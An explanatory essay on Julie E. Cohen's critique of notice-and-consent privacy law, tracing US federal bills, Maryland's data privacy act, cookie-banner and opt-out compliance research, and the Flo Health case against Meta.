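# Julie E. Cohen's "How (Not) to Write a Privacy Law" and her critique of notice and consent

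## The privacy bills Cohen criticised, and what legislators have done since

Julie E. Cohen is a law professor at Georgetown University who writes about privacy, copyright and technology. On 23 March 2021 the Knight First Amendment Institute, a free-speech centre at Columbia University, published her essay *How (Not) to Write a Privacy Law*, a critique of the privacy bills then circulating in the United States Congress. She argues that laws based on individual consent and rights cannot restrain businesses that depend on large-scale data collection, and that public regulators should set concrete requirements for what firms do with data. The essay's three parts address individual rights, the design of regulators, and enforcement, in that order.

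### How American privacy law works

The United States has no general federal statute on what businesses may do with personal data. It has federal laws for particular sectors, a growing number of state laws, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which acts against unfair or deceptive business practices. Much of this law relies on notice and consent, which allows a firm to process personal data once it has disclosed its practices and the person has agreed or not objected. Under the least demanding version of this rule, the company behind a weather app may sell a log of its users' movements if it discloses the sale in its privacy policy and they keep using the app.

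Newer laws add control rights, which let individuals consent to or refuse the processing of data about them, see that data, and correct or delete it. Opt-in rules require a person's agreement before processing begins, while opt-out rules allow processing until the person objects. The default therefore determines what happens to the data of anyone who does nothing.

Most of the bills in Cohen's essay would have put the FTC in charge. She thinks their sponsors underestimated the consequences of that choice. The FTC has no authority over the common-carrier side of information businesses (roughly, carrying other people's communications, as a phone company does), which a different agency regulates. It also has very little money and weaker powers to make rules and punish violations than other independent agencies. Cohen considers these limits to have always been political, and thinks a sponsor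 who chooses the FTC without lifting them endorses them, knowingly or not.

### The bills of 2019 and 2020

The legal scholar Ari Waldman, writing in the online journal Jotwell in February 2021, counted nine comprehensive federal privacy bills or drafts between 2018 and 2020, and 42 bills in 28 states. Cohen's essay deals with the 116th Congress (2019–2020). Representative Anna Eshoo's Online Privacy Act, Senator Edward Markey's Privacy Bill of Rights Act and Senator Maria Cantwell's Consumer Online Privacy Rights Act all required opt-in consent. Cantwell's bill also imposed general duties on firms and let consumers sue over breaches. Senator Ron Wyden's Mind Your Own Business Act used opt-out consent and had the FTC run a national "Do Not Track" system. The essay groups Senator Marsha Blackburn's BROWSER Act with Wyden's bill, though a footnote specifies that it used opt-in for sensitive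 information and opt-out for the rest.

Reformers repeatedly cited two state laws as models, and these also split between opt-in and opt-out. Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act requires opt-in consent for biometric data such as fingerprints. The California Consumer Privacy Act covers personal data generally and lets people opt out.

Cohen considers the choice between the two defaults secondary because the bills make individual users responsible for governing data either way.

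### Property thinking

Cohen argues that the bills rest on property thinking, the assumption that giving individuals control over a resource will lead to good collective governance of it. She concedes that none of the bills says people own their data, and bases her argument on how the bills work. Most begin by assigning rights to consumers, who then give them up by agreeing or failing to object, much as a landowner grants a right of way. After that, little or nothing in these bills governs what firms do with everyone's data taken together.

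The assumption has a serious argument behind it. Someone who controls a field decides who may use it and lives with the result, so they have a reason to decide well. Private control also takes less coordination, since no committee has to meet. If a railway needs forty fields, it can bargain with forty owners. Property theorists such as Henry Smith accept that this approach gives too little weight to some collective harms, but they hold that collective governance is burdensome enough for private control to be the default and outside regulation the exception.

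Cohen grants that the reasoning behind consent makes some sense between two parties, as when a visitor asks to cross someone's land or a patient agrees to an operation. But she says that even in property and medicine it has failed spectacularly where collective interests were at stake, in land use and in the ethics of medical research.

Cohen sees two further failures with networked data. First, the user's choice comes too late. By the time a settings page appears, firms have already fixed who will receive the data, through what code and on what contract terms, and the user can only pick among the options on the page. Cohen calls this kind of governance "atomistic and post hoc", meaning that it works one person at a time and after the fact. Second, refusing to share information may not keep it from the firm. Firms draw inferences about a person from behaviour or from other people's data,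 and these can replace the very fact that the person withheld. A user who switches off location tracking, for example, may only change how the firm finds out where they are. Cohen notes that most of the bills did not clearly extend control rights to inferred data.

Waldman's article, a review of work by the legal scholar Salome Viljoen, has a case that I think no bargaining between owners could reach.

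A man uploads a photo of his tattoo, a company trains a facial recognition tool on it, and the police arrest someone else because the tool links him to the uploader. The uploader may well have agreed to the terms of service, but nobody asked the arrested man for consent, and the transaction included no data of his that he could have withheld.

One reply is to keep the individual rights but pool them in data cooperatives that would bargain for all their members. Cohen knew of no working example in 2021. She also doubts that one would scale, because shared governance works best in small, fairly uniform communities managing something with clear boundaries.

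### The three proposals she rated highest

Only two of the bills introduced in that Congress came close to what Cohen wanted, and she found a fatal flaw in each. Eshoo's bill would have created an independent privacy agency with strong enforcement powers, but it focused the agency's rulemaking mainly on violations of a much longer list of control rights, so the agency would have spent much of its effort checking that firms honoured individual choices. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's Data Protection Act would also have set up an independent agency, to oversee "high-risk data practices" such as profiling and the processing of biometric data, but it restricted the agency with conditions like those that limit the FTC.

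Cohen thought more highly of the Data Accountability and Transparency Act (DATA Act), a draft bill that Senator Sherrod Brown had not yet introduced. It forbids some uses of personal data outright, bans several forms of data-driven discrimination, and has an independent agency supervise the testing of automated decision systems. It also keeps a set of control rights and limits enforcement in a way modelled on the FTC's statute. Even so, Cohen wrote that its newer provisions could form "the kernel of a viable privacy governance regime".

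A new agency would fail this demanding standard if it mostly enforced individual choices or had only the FTC's powers. A sponsor worried about getting enough votes might fairly object that nobody had introduced the proposal Cohen liked best.

### What Congress did next

Cohen predicted that legislation on the consensus model would "excuse business as usual". That can't be tested directly at the federal level because Congress has yet to pass a comprehensive privacy law, but we can check whether the drafting of bills has changed.

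In 2022 the House Energy and Commerce Committee approved the American Data Privacy and Protection Act by 53 votes to 2, according to NAFCU, a credit-union association that opposed the bill. It never reached a floor vote. In June 2024 the same committee was due to vote on a successor, the American Privacy Rights Act, but abruptly cancelled the meeting without giving a reason in its notice, according to Lauren Feiner of The Verge. The legislative news service Legis1 blames the repeated failures on disputes over whether federal law should override state privacy laws and whether consumers should be able to sue. Cohen had dismissed the debate over private and public lawsuits as "an unproductive distraction" from building better public enforcement.

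House Republicans made the next attempt. Representative John Joyce introduced the *Securing and Establishing Consumer Uniform Rights and Enforcement over Data Act* (2026), or SECURE Data Act, on 21 April 2026. Its opening sections closely match Cohen's 2021 description of privacy bills. They give consumers the right to see, correct, delete and move their data. Consumers may also opt out of targeted advertising, the sale of their data, and profiling used to make decisions with legal or similarly significant effects. Firms need a person's consent for sensitive data. For each right, a person may send each firm two free requests a year.

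The bill does require data minimisation, which means a firm may collect no more data than its stated purpose needs, but the firm chooses that purpose. If the weather app's privacy notice lists advertising as a purpose, the app may collect whatever is "adequate, relevant, and reasonably necessary" for advertising.

Connecticut already has a similar rule, and its Attorney General has called it an "exploitable standard" because businesses can justify unnecessary collection by disclosing it. Caitriona Fitzgerald (2026), deputy director of the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), quoted him in her testimony on the federal bill. The Attorney General's complaint carries more weight than EPIC's agreement with Cohen, because he has to enforce the rule, while EPIC is an advocacy group and Cohen has sat on its advisory board.

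Both sides raised doubts about consent at the House hearing on 3 June, according to Roll Call's *Consent questions raised at data privacy bill hearing* (2026). Representative Cliff Bentz, a Republican, said he often scrolls quickly through policies and clicks "yes". His colleague Kat Cammack wanted "a blatant opt-in" before firms share data. That would change the default but still leave governance to individual users, which is what Cohen objects to. Fitzgerald told the hearing that the bill was weaker on data minimisation than the earlier bipartisan ones. If she is right, federal drafting moved away from the consent model for a while and then returned to it.

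Little had changed on government data. Cohen complained in 2021 that American law tends to treat lawfully acquired data as the government's to use, and that no bill in the 116th Congress dealt with this. The SECURE Data Act would make firms disclose the categories of data they share with government bodies. A separate proposal, the Federal Data Stewardship Act, which Congresswoman April McClain Delaney introduced on 3 December 2026, concerns the government's own handling of data. *Representative April McClain Delaney Introduces Bill to Strengthen Privacy Protections* (2026) presents it as a way for Americans to hold the administration accountable for how it handles personal data.

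### Maryland's limits on collection

Maryland has enacted a different kind of law, the Maryland Online Data Privacy Act, which Governor Wes Moore signed on 9 May 2024. It took effect on 1 October 2025 but does not apply to processing before 1 April 2026, according to the *Maryland Online Data Privacy Act Summary* (2024) from CCIA, a technology trade association. It covers businesses that handle the data of at least 35,000 Maryland consumers in a year, or at least 10,000 if selling data brings in more than a fifth of their revenue. The table compares its main limits, taken from the codified text that Counsel Stack reproduces, with those of the SECURE Data Act.

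| | SECURE Data Act (federal bill) | Maryland's Act (in force) |
|---|---|---|
| Collecting personal data | What the firm's disclosed purposes reasonably need | What a product or service the consumer requested reasonably needs |
| Collecting sensitive data | With consent | Only if strictly necessary for a product or service the consumer requested |
| Selling sensitive data | With consent | Never |
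| Using data for a new, incompatible purpose | With consent | With consent |

The first row matters most for Cohen's argument. Under the federal bill, a firm can expand what it may collect by rewriting its privacy notice. In Maryland, the limit depends on what the customer asked for, so a weather app may collect the location it needs for a forecast but cannot collect more by adding a line to its policy. Maryland also bans the sale of sensitive data, even if the user agrees. Sensitive data includes health data, religious beliefs, sexual orientation, immigration status, biometrics, and location to within 1,750 feet.

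Maryland legislators seem to have taken consent out on purpose. The session law, the *Maryland Online Data Privacy Act of 2024*, still shows the wording they struck from the bill. One struck phrase attached a consent condition to the rule on collecting sensitive data. Another would have allowed firms to sell the data of 13- to 17-year-olds who consented. The codified Act bans firms from selling a person's data or targeting advertising to them if the firm knew or should have known that the person was under 18.

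The Maryland Act still uses consent, as the last row of the table shows. It also gives Marylanders the familiar control rights, including opt-outs from targeted advertising and from the sale of data that is not sensitive. Cohen criticised European data protection law for setting general duties without concrete standards, and parts of the Act are open to the same criticism. The "reasonably necessary" requirement is one such general duty. According to the Maryland Attorney General's guide, *Data Privacy in Maryland*, a business can work out what the phrase means from what a reasonable consumer would expect. The ban on selling sensitive data is much closer to the concrete requirements Cohen asked for.

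The Act created no new regulator either. The Attorney General enforces it, with penalties of up to $10,000 for each violation and $25,000 for each repeat, and can also seek disgorgement, which makes violators give up their profits from the unlawful conduct. In February 2026, two state senators proposed a bill to create a Division of Data Protection within that office. The Act exempts state and local government. House Bill 711, which became law on 31 May 2026 according to LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2026), addressed part of that gap, as one version of the bill dealt with access to public records for immigration enforcement.

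The Attorney General's guide lists no enforcement cases. The Act applies only to processing since April 2026, so it is too early to tell whether firms in Maryland now collect less personal data.

If passed, the SECURE Data Act would override state laws on the subjects it covers. Maryland's Attorney General, Anthony Brown, joined a coalition of 18 attorneys general and state agencies against it on the day of the June hearing. His office warned in *Attorney General Brown Opposes Federal Legislation That Would Weaken State Privacy Protections* (2026) that the bill would supplant Maryland's protections. At the end of August 2026, LegiScan's *US HB8413* (2026) listed no formal action on the bill since its referral to committee in April. The bill will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the session ends in January 2027.

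## Consent banners and the case against individual control

Most people know notice and consent from the cookie banner, and Cohen's 2021 essay used the banner as a warning of what the American bills would produce. Cookies are small files that can identify a browser from one visit to the next. European law generally requires websites to get a visitor's agreement before using cookies for advertising, so websites show a banner asking for it.

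### Where a click goes

When someone clicks "reject all" on a news site, the pop-up is probably a consent management panel, a standard product that records visitors' choices and passes them to many firms. In *A Cross-Country Analysis of GDPR Cookie Banners*, Nouwens, Kristensen and colleagues (2025) examined 254,148 popular websites in 31 European countries and found consent pop-ups on 67% of them. Outside suppliers provided at least two-thirds of the pop-ups, and three companies held 37% of that market.

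*Dark Patterns after the GDPR* (Nouwens, Liccardi and colleagues, 2020), which Cohen cites, explains how consent panels work. The panel's code checks where the visitor is and searches the browser for an earlier choice. If it finds none, it shows the pop-up and records the answer. On sites that follow the advertising industry's main European standard, the panel then turns the answer into a string listing which firms may use the visitor's data and for which purposes. Code from other companies can read the string on the page, and the site may also attach it to the requests it sends them, as Kancherla, Bielova and colleagues explain in *Johnny Can't Revoke Consent Either* (2025).

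The click changes very little besides the contents of the string. An advertising trade body, IAB Europe, wrote the list of purposes, and the visitor has no say in which firms the site works with, what its contracts with them contain, or whether it contacts them at all. If a site made no contact after a refusal, the firms would get no data from the visit. Yu, Yin and Zimmeck (2026), in *Global Web, Local Privacy?*, criticise online advertising for using a weaker method, in which the site contacts the ad company as usual, attaches a note of the refusal, and relies on the company to discard the data.

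Cohen thinks these panels arose because smaller firms couldn't afford to handle consent on their own. She compares them to the organisations that license copyrighted works in bulk, which can process huge numbers of low-value transactions because everyone gets the same few options. She argues that this standardisation makes meaningful consent to the use of personal data even harder, and that consent becomes a "fig leaf" that firms use to comply with the law. She expected the panels to spread quickly in the United States if it adopted European-style consent rules. California has only an opt-out law, but *One String to Rule Them All* (Aziz and Wilson, 2026) reports that by August 2025 one supplier's panel was on 17.8% of the 7,403 popular sites visited from there.

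### Four objections to relying on consent

Cohen makes four separate objections, and better banners would answer only some of them.

The choices are too complex for people to understand what they are agreeing to. When Nouwens and colleagues studied British websites in 2019, the sites that listed the firms receiving data named a median of 315. Where sites also described those firms, the descriptions averaged 7,985 words, or about half an hour's reading. In the team's experiment, only 17 of participants' 1,280 answers to consent pop-ups agreed to a particular selection of purposes or firms. The researchers couldn't tell whether people were unable to make such detailed choices, uninterested or tired of being asked.

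Consent interfaces are also easy to manipulate. The 2019 survey covered the five most common consent panels on the 10,000 most popular websites in the United Kingdom, and the team's software could read the panels on 680 sites. Under three minimum conditions that the researchers based on European law, visitors had to agree by a clear action, refusing everything had to be as easy as accepting everything, and no optional box could be ticked in advance. Only 11.8% of the 680 sites met all three. Half had no "reject all" button anywhere, and 16.8% counted visiting the site as consent.

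To measure the effect of design, the team gave 40 people a browser extension that showed them different consent pop-ups during their normal browsing. Removing the "reject all" button from the first page raised the consent rate by 22 to 23 percentage points. The sample was small, young and mostly university-educated, and everyone lived in the United States, so the exact figure may not hold elsewhere. But each participant saw every design, so differences between people are unlikely to explain the result.

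This objection may be the easiest to answer, however, because a regulator can order a website to add a button. *A history of GDPR cookie banner compliance* (Dimova, Toubiana and colleagues, 2026) used archived pages to follow 11,364 European websites over six years. The share that met the requirement for a "reject all" option rose from 2.94% in 2018 to 30.66% in 2024, and compliance was higher where regulators had been more active. After the French regulator penalised Google in December 2021 for not putting a reject button beside the accept button, Google changed its banner across the European Union.

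Nouwens and colleagues had found little evidence in 2025 that regulators' guidance and fines had made a difference. Their study compared countries at one moment, so it was less able to detect change than a study that follows the same sites over time. But Dimova's team missed about half the banners, and one of its members works for the French regulator. Even by the team's figures, most sites still fell short after six years. In *A Large-Scale Evaluation of Cookie Notice Privacy and Accessibility* (May 2026), Clarke and Mehrnezhad faulted half of the 1,058 UK notices they examined. A third of all the notices had no direct way to refuse, and another 17% made the accept button more prominent.

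Even a perfectly fair banner wouldn't give people control over inferred data. Someone might refuse to let a health site share what they read there, but an advertising company could still guess their medical condition from their shopping. Lawmakers could extend control rights to inferred data, which Cohen places at the core of advertising businesses, but people would first have to find out that a firm had made an inference about them. The audits discussed below can't show how often firms make these inferences, because they record what a browser sends and receives, while firms draw inferences on their own computers.

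Cohen's main objection is that individual choices come after the system has been designed and cannot alter it. A refusal may remove one person's data from an advertising auction, but the auction's rules and participants stay the same. A defender of consent could reply that if enough people refused, firms would lose money and have to redesign their systems. For that to work, refusals must at least take effect.

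### Whether firms honour a refusal

Clarke and Mehrnezhad loaded each site afresh to see what it did before any choice, after acceptance and after refusal. Sites with a notice made an average of 43.4 requests to trackers before the visitor chose. The average rose to 218.5 after acceptance but only to 44.5 after refusal. Refusing prevented most of the tracking that accepting would have started, so "fig leaf" is too strong a description.

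But refusing rarely stopped the tracking that had begun before the visitor chose. On 62% of the sites where the refusal went through, the number of tracker requests rose after the visitor refused, though the medians of 16 and 18 suggest that many of the increases were small. *Intractable Cookie Crumbs* (2025) similarly reports that after a refusal and a reload, websites stopped sending only about 25% of the tracking cookies they had been sending before any choice.

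People who withdraw their consent fare worse. On 101 of 136 sites tested in 2024, Kancherla and colleagues found outside firms that had received the visitor's acceptance but not the later withdrawal. The website might record the withdrawal correctly while some of those firms still had only the acceptance.

Californians can avoid much of the clicking by using a browser that sends Global Privacy Control, a signal to every site they visit not to sell or share their data. An earlier signal, Do Not Track, failed largely because no law required sites to obey it, as Zimmeck, Pandit and colleagues recount in *Can the GPC standard eliminate consent banners in the EU?* (2025). California requires businesses covered by its privacy law to obey Global Privacy Control, and browser makers must offer an opt-out signal by 1 January 2027. The European Commission proposed machine-readable choices for Europe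 in November 2025.

A signal like this deals with much of the first two objections, because the user makes one decision in a place that websites don't control. It does nothing about inferred data, and it still depends on the firms that receive it to honor it. Aziz and Wilson tested it in August 2025 on sites that use the advertising industry's standard formats for recording opt-outs, and only about 47% recorded the opt-out. They also tried opting out through panels and by inserting the opt-out codes themselves. Whichever method they used, only 5–7% of sites stopped loading all tracking pixels (invisible images that report a visit), although 57–64% loaded fewer. In their data, 82.7% of advertisers never received a consent string (the code that records a user's choice) in either of the industry's American formats. Some of those companies may be allowed to handle the data as service providers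 under private contracts, which outsiders can't check, but the rest could hardly act on a choice they hadn't received.

Compliance has improved somewhat. *Websites' Global Privacy Control Compliance at Scale and over Time* (Hausladen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found that in April 2024, 45% of relevant sites recorded the signal in every format they used. The 2025 rate is barely higher, but the rate for the newer of the industry's two formats rose from 15% to 47% between the two studies. *Privacy Preference Controls for Agentic Systems* (2026) describes compliance as improving steadily but slowly.

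The privacy company webXray studied Californian web traffic in March 2026 and found advertising cookies on 55% of the sites it checked even after an opt-out, according to 404 Media's *Google, Microsoft, Meta All Tracking You Even When You Opt Out*. Google, Microsoft and Meta objected to the audit. The 55% figure doesn't prove that many sites broke the law, because California restricts the sale and sharing of data but lets websites set cookies.

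The evidence gives the least support to Cohen's view that the choice between opt-in and opt-out is secondary. Yu and colleagues loaded the same 525 globally popular sites from ten countries and found 50.5% fewer connections to trackers from Germany and Spain, where the law requires opt-in, than from the countries outside the EU. The default can't explain all of this difference, because Germany and Spain also had the most active regulators in the study, and some of the non-EU countries had opt-in laws but little enforcement. Still, halving connections to trackers is a large effect for a supposedly secondary matter. The result does fit Cohen's wider view in one respect, because the researchers didn't click on any banners, so the protection came from a rule that lawmakers had set for everyone.

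### Data cooperatives

If individuals are too weak to change the terms, they could try bargaining together through data cooperatives, which could also hire people to read the 7,985 words.

Cohen doubts that shared governance works in large, mixed groups, and she argues that differences in power would also hinder cooperatives as they grew. Her main comparison is open-source software, which programmers release for others to use and modify under a common licence. She says such licensing spread fairly well for about two decades, while most internet developers were hobbyists and research scientists, but much less well once it conflicted with the interests of large technology companies. Creative Commons, a set of licences that let authors share their work freely, never extended to the large commercial publishers and studios.

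The first comparison, with open-source software, is questionable because large technology companies now use and release a lot of it. Cohen could answer that they do so when it suits them, whereas a data cooperative would need them to accept terms that cost them money. She also points out that consent rules have already encouraged firms, rather than individuals, to organise collectively through consent panels.

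Inferred data would be a problem for cooperatives too, because a firm that had lost access to the members' data could still learn about them from similar people outside the cooperative. To prevent that, the cooperative would have to recruit almost everyone, which brings back Cohen's doubts about size.

### Do individual rights still have a use?

Cohen's critique belongs to a wider dispute among privacy scholars about control rights. Ari Waldman argues in *Privacy's Rights Trap* (2022) that individual rights crowd out structural reform. A legislature that has given people a right to delete their data can claim to have dealt with privacy, and firms can answer the requests without changing their business. The SECURE Data Act fits that pattern, with its long list of rights and weak limit on collection. But Maryland's law combines the usual rights with a ban on selling sensitive data, so rights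 don't rule out structural reform, though they may make it less likely.

Daniel Solove takes a milder view of rights in *The Limitations of Privacy Rights* (2023). He thinks they are useful but that lawmakers expect too much of them, because people can't manage their relationships with every firm that holds their data. He is more critical of consent in *Murky Consent* (2024), where he argues that most privacy consent is fictitious and that the law should let it authorise only limited uses of data, with firms still owing duties such as loyalty to the people concerned. Cohen agrees about the problem with consent, but in her 2021 essay she objects to relying on such broad duties. She writes that she trusts her desk chair not to collapse, but that if it did, a manufacturing standard would be far more useful than a discussion of her relationship with the manufacturer.

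Margot Kaminski defends rights most directly in *The Case for Data Privacy Rights* (2022). She accepts that they are insufficient but considers them necessary because they protect people's dignity and form part of how regulation works. Someone who asks a company what it knows about them deserves an answer, even if the answer changes nothing about the company's business. California's enforcement of the individual right to opt out shows how a right can also support regulation. The state penalised Sephora $1.2 million in 2022 and Disney $2.75 million in February 2026 for ignoring the browser signal, according to The Record's *Big tech fails to opt out users requesting not to be tracked*.

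This is a good reply to Cohen's most sweeping claim, that relying on individual control "makes no sense whatsoever" for large networked systems. Cohen also complains that European regulators fall back on control rights because they are the easiest thing to enforce, but on Kaminski's account, giving regulators something to enforce is one of the purposes of a right. Cohen and Kaminski are closer on dignity than they first seem, since Cohen accepts that enforcement cases can vindicate dignity. The draft bill Cohen liked best also kept a set of control rights.

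Kaminski's reply does little to answer Cohen's four objections. The French action against Google suggests that regulators can use rights to make banners less manipulative. But a right to refuse doesn't make a list of 315 firms easier to understand, stop a company from inferring what someone has withheld, or let the visitor to the news site decide which firms the site will contact.

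## Data sent from apps to Facebook: Cohen's proposed limits and penalties

An app can pass data to other companies without showing its user a banner. Flo, a popular period-tracking app, did so between 2016 and 2019 through Facebook's software development kit (SDK). An SDK is ready-made code that a platform gives to app makers, and it may also send user data back to the platform. Cohen doesn't mention Flo in her 2021 Knight Institute essay, but she wants privacy law to deal with SDKs because they collect and transmit data in ways that app developers often don't understand.

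### What Flo sent

New Flo users had to complete a short survey. The first question asked how the app could help, with answers such as "I want to get pregnant" and "I just want to track my cycle". When a woman tapped "Next", Flo's code logged the question and her answer, then called Facebook's code, which sent both to Facebook's servers. Serge Egelman, a Berkeley computer scientist working for the users who later sued, found this by examining the app's code and capturing its network traffic. The *Amended Order re Post-Trial Motions* (2025) from the US District Court for the Northern District of California describes his findings.

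The SDK sent only whether a woman knew the date of her last period, not the date itself. But Flo then calculated where she was in her cycle, and the SDK sent the result, such as day 16 and a label for the days after the fertile window. It also sent her age and the device and advertising identifiers that Meta, Facebook's parent company, could use to match the record to a Facebook profile. The SDK collected these identifiers even if she had no profile.

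Meta's own expert testified that app developers choose which events to log. Flo therefore chose to log the answers about pregnancy, while the SDK sent the identifiers automatically. Cohen's point about developers who don't understand their SDKs may explain why the identifiers were shared, but not why Flo logged the pregnancy answers.

### The FTC settlement and the verdict against Meta

The FTC settled with Flo in 2021. According to MediaPost's *Meta Violated California Wiretap Law, Jury Finds*, the settlement required Flo to tell users about the earlier sharing and get their permission before sharing health information again. The FTC therefore relied on notice and consent to address a failure of notice and consent. The settlement applied only to Flo and did not change Facebook's SDK.

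Users sued Flo, Meta, Google and an analytics company called Flurry. Google agreed to pay $48 million and Flo $8 million, according to Courthouse News' *Menstrual app privacy suit nears $56 million payday*, and Flurry's $3.5 million brought the total to $59.5 million. Only Meta took the case to a verdict. On 1 August 2025 (Labaton Keller Sucharow, *Frasco v. Flo Health Inc*), the jury found that Meta had eavesdropped on or recorded the women's communications with the app without their consent, violating the California Invasion of Privacy Act, a 1960s wiretapping law. Judge James Donato refused to overturn the verdict in September.

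The Act allows $5,000 per violation. *Flo Privacy Suit May Cost Meta Billions as Judge Backs Users* (Bloomberg Law, 2025) reported that the plaintiffs' lawyers told the judge up to 1.6 million people might claim, which would cost Meta $8 billion. In August 2026, *Meta's litigation bill mounts; next legal hit could reach $6 billion* (Dinzeo and Swift, 2026) gave a lower figure and still described the bill as potential. Meta was preparing an appeal by September 2025, according to *Meta Set To Appeal Flo Privacy Verdict As Users Seek Billions* (Grande, 2025).

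### Whether the verdict answers Cohen's doubts about lawsuits

In 2021 Cohen thought that new privacy rights people could enforce by suing would achieve little, because courts had made it much harder to bring class actions and to establish standing (a sufficient stake to be heard in court). The Flo case is evidence against the strongest version of that view. Even the lower estimate of Meta's bill exceeds the FTC's $5 billion fine against Facebook in 2019.

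Standing to sue became even harder to establish three months after Cohen's essay. In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), a credit bureau had wrongly flagged 8,185 people as possible matches for names on a government list of terrorists and other criminals. The Supreme Court allowed damages claims over those alerts only from the 1,853 people whose reports had gone to other businesses, because only they had suffered a concrete harm. Congress can create a privacy right, but people can't get damages in federal court by showing only that a company violated it.

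The Flo plaintiffs met this requirement. Donato found a concrete injury to the women's right to control access to their private information, whatever Meta later did to anonymise it. This gives some support to Kaminski's defence of individual rights, since the women could sue because they had lost that control.

Other plaintiffs have done worse. In July 2026 a federal court refused to certify a class suing the company Magnite under the same California law, because it would have had to examine each member's injury separately, according to Mayer Brown's *California District Court Relies on Popa v. Microsoft to Deny Class Certification* (2026). Law360's *Meta Beats Calif. Drivers' DMV Data Collection Suit* reports that another judge dismissed a suit over Meta's tracking software and California's motor vehicle department, in which the plaintiffs hadn't shown that Meta received anything personal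 or embarrassing. But a judge has certified four classes of Facebook users over data from healthcare websites, according to Law360's *Meta Users Win Class Cert. In Pixel Healthcare Data Suit*. From these few cases, it seems easier to proceed with a suit over health data than with one over other tracking.

Cohen's other objection, that lawsuits don't change how systems work, holds up better. Flo had stopped sending the data more than six years before the verdict. The claim also depended on the lack of consent, and Flo had promised confidentiality, so a franker privacy policy might have protected Meta from liability. A trial verdict also sets no precedent, as Bloomberg Law's *Meta’s Health Privacy Trial Loss Spotlights Power of Wiretapping* points out. But Cohen accepts that private suits can make a company account for its actions, and the Flo trial put the workings of the SDK on the public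 record almost line by line.

### Why not loyalty, antitrust or European law?

Some privacy scholars would make companies owe their users duties of loyalty, care and confidentiality, much as a lawyer owes them to a client. Telling an advertising business that a Flo user wants to get pregnant would seem a clear breach of loyalty. Cohen was addressing this idea in 2021 when she used her desk chair as an example to argue that the "relationship" is really a mass-market product and so needs product standards. She also points to corporate law, where similar duties have often given way to managers' self-interest and pressure from shareholders. It would also be hard to apply such a duty to Facebook in the Flo case, because some of the women had no relationship with the company.

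The best reply is that a general duty can cover conduct nobody has thought to write a rule about. Even without a standard for SDKs, a court could have held Flo to a duty of loyalty. Cohen concedes that lawmakers could spell out such duties, and the more precisely they did, the less she and the loyalty scholars would disagree. Woodrow Hartzog, a leading advocate of the loyalty approach, co-signed the 2026 Georgetown paper on enforcement, although co-signers don't necessarily endorse every idea in it. Loyalty seems useful as a backstop, but app makers would still need a rule on what an SDK may send.

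Antitrust would have done less for Flo's users. If a court had separated Facebook from Instagram, the SDK could still have sent the same data to Facebook. Cohen argues that breaking up a company does little for privacy unless the remedy also covers the data flows it has licensed. Some antitrust remedies could even make things worse, such as an order requiring Facebook to share its data with competitors, which would give more companies the women's answers.

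European law comes closer to what Cohen wants. It requires data minimisation and purpose limitation, a duty not to reuse data for incompatible purposes, which Cohen says most of the American bills didn't take seriously. But she sees "a hole at the center" of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), Europe's main privacy law, because it requires firms to design for data protection without specifying the designs. Flo could have argued that it needed to know users' goals to improve the app, and a regulator would have had to argue about what "needed" meant.

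Defenders of the GDPR can answer that courts turn general principles into firm limits over time. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that Meta's use of personal data for behavioural advertising was not a "legitimate interest" (discussed in law professor Jane Bambauer's 2024 paper *How to Get the Property Out of Privacy Law*). The ruling drew a real limit from a vague phrase, but it came five years after the GDPR took effect, and Meta's obvious alternative was to ask users for consent. Health data has stronger protection because firms may not process it without a specific exception, but for an app like Flo, the natural exception is the user's explicit consent.

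### Rules for SDKs and location data

In her 2021 essay, Cohen proposes concrete requirements modeled on design rules from consumer finance and on audits and stress tests from banking. Regulators would monitor firms continuously. Both firms and regulators would have to tell the public more about what they do, and claims of trade secrecy would receive less deference. Private auditors could help only if they answered to a public authority. Monitoring would have suited the Flo case well. Egelman found the transmissions by capturing the app's traffic, and an inspector could have done the same while they were still happening.

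The essay says little about what such rules should contain, but *Designing Policymaking Mechanisms for Regulatory Dynamism*, a Georgetown paper by Cohen, Edwards and colleagues (2025), proposes data flow restrictions. These limit what data firms may collect, where they may store it and how they may move or use it, regardless of what the user has agreed to. Maryland's ban on selling sensitive data is one such rule. The last column of the table summarises the paper's options for location data, which it uses as an example. The middle column applies the same categories to Flo, which the paper doesn't discuss.

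| Limit on | Flo and the Facebook SDK | Location data |
|---|---|---|
| Collection | The SDK may not take answers about periods or pregnancy | Apps may not collect precise coordinates at all |
| Storage | Flo calculates the day of the cycle on the phone and keeps it there | Coordinates stay in secure storage on the phone |
| Use | The SDK's data may help to fix faults but not to target advertising | Only registered apps may use the coordinates, or only for particular purposes |

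A regulator could choose among these rules. The ban on collection is the simplest to check but would rule out some useful services, such as turn-by-turn directions. Under the storage rule, a weather app could still request a forecast for the whole town without sending anyone the user's exact position.

The Georgetown team also proposes design requirements, which are specific criteria that an agency writes, tests and revises. These could cover code that users never see, such as an SDK. The agency might require the SDK to stop collecting identifiers automatically and to replace free-form event names with a fixed list. With free-form names, Flo could evade a ban on pregnancy data by renaming the event "E17" and telling its advertising partners what that meant. Because many developers use Facebook's SDK, changing it would affect far more apps than a settlement with Flo could.

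Developers would lose some of the benefits of SDKs, which help them find faults and see which features people use. Egelman himself called using SDKs good engineering practice. Cohen and her co-authors want regulators to start with provisional limits and adjust them as evidence comes in. That makes sense for a question like how often an app may check someone's location, but it helps less in deciding whether Facebook should receive pregnancy data, because that disagreement isn't about a number.

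### Cohen's three enforcement tools

Cohen's essay also proposes three ways to enforce such requirements. One would require large platforms to police smaller firms, so Facebook would check what apps sent through its SDK and cut off those that broke the rules. Before the Flo trial, Meta argued that there was no proof it had obtained the data intentionally, and it pointed to its terms. Under Cohen's proposal, having the right terms wouldn't be enough, because Facebook would be responsible for keeping the data out. Facebook can profit from the data it would be policing, so a public regulator would have to check its work.

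Cohen also proposes disgorgement of unlawful profits. Courts and agencies tend to require a traceable economic injury, which many people with privacy complaints can't show. Cohen would instead tie the remedy to breaches of the public requirements and let regulators set a method for calculating the profits. At least part of the money would pay for oversight instead of going to consumers in small payments. The Flo settlements are an example of the small payouts she dislikes. The plaintiffs' lawyers expected an average of $25 to $96 per claimant, and the administrator expected only 6% of eligible people to file claims. In October 2026 Donato said he would approve the settlements but cut the lawyers' $19 million fee request by 5%, according to Law360's *Judge 'Put Off' By Atty Fee Bid In $59.5M Menstrual App Deal*.

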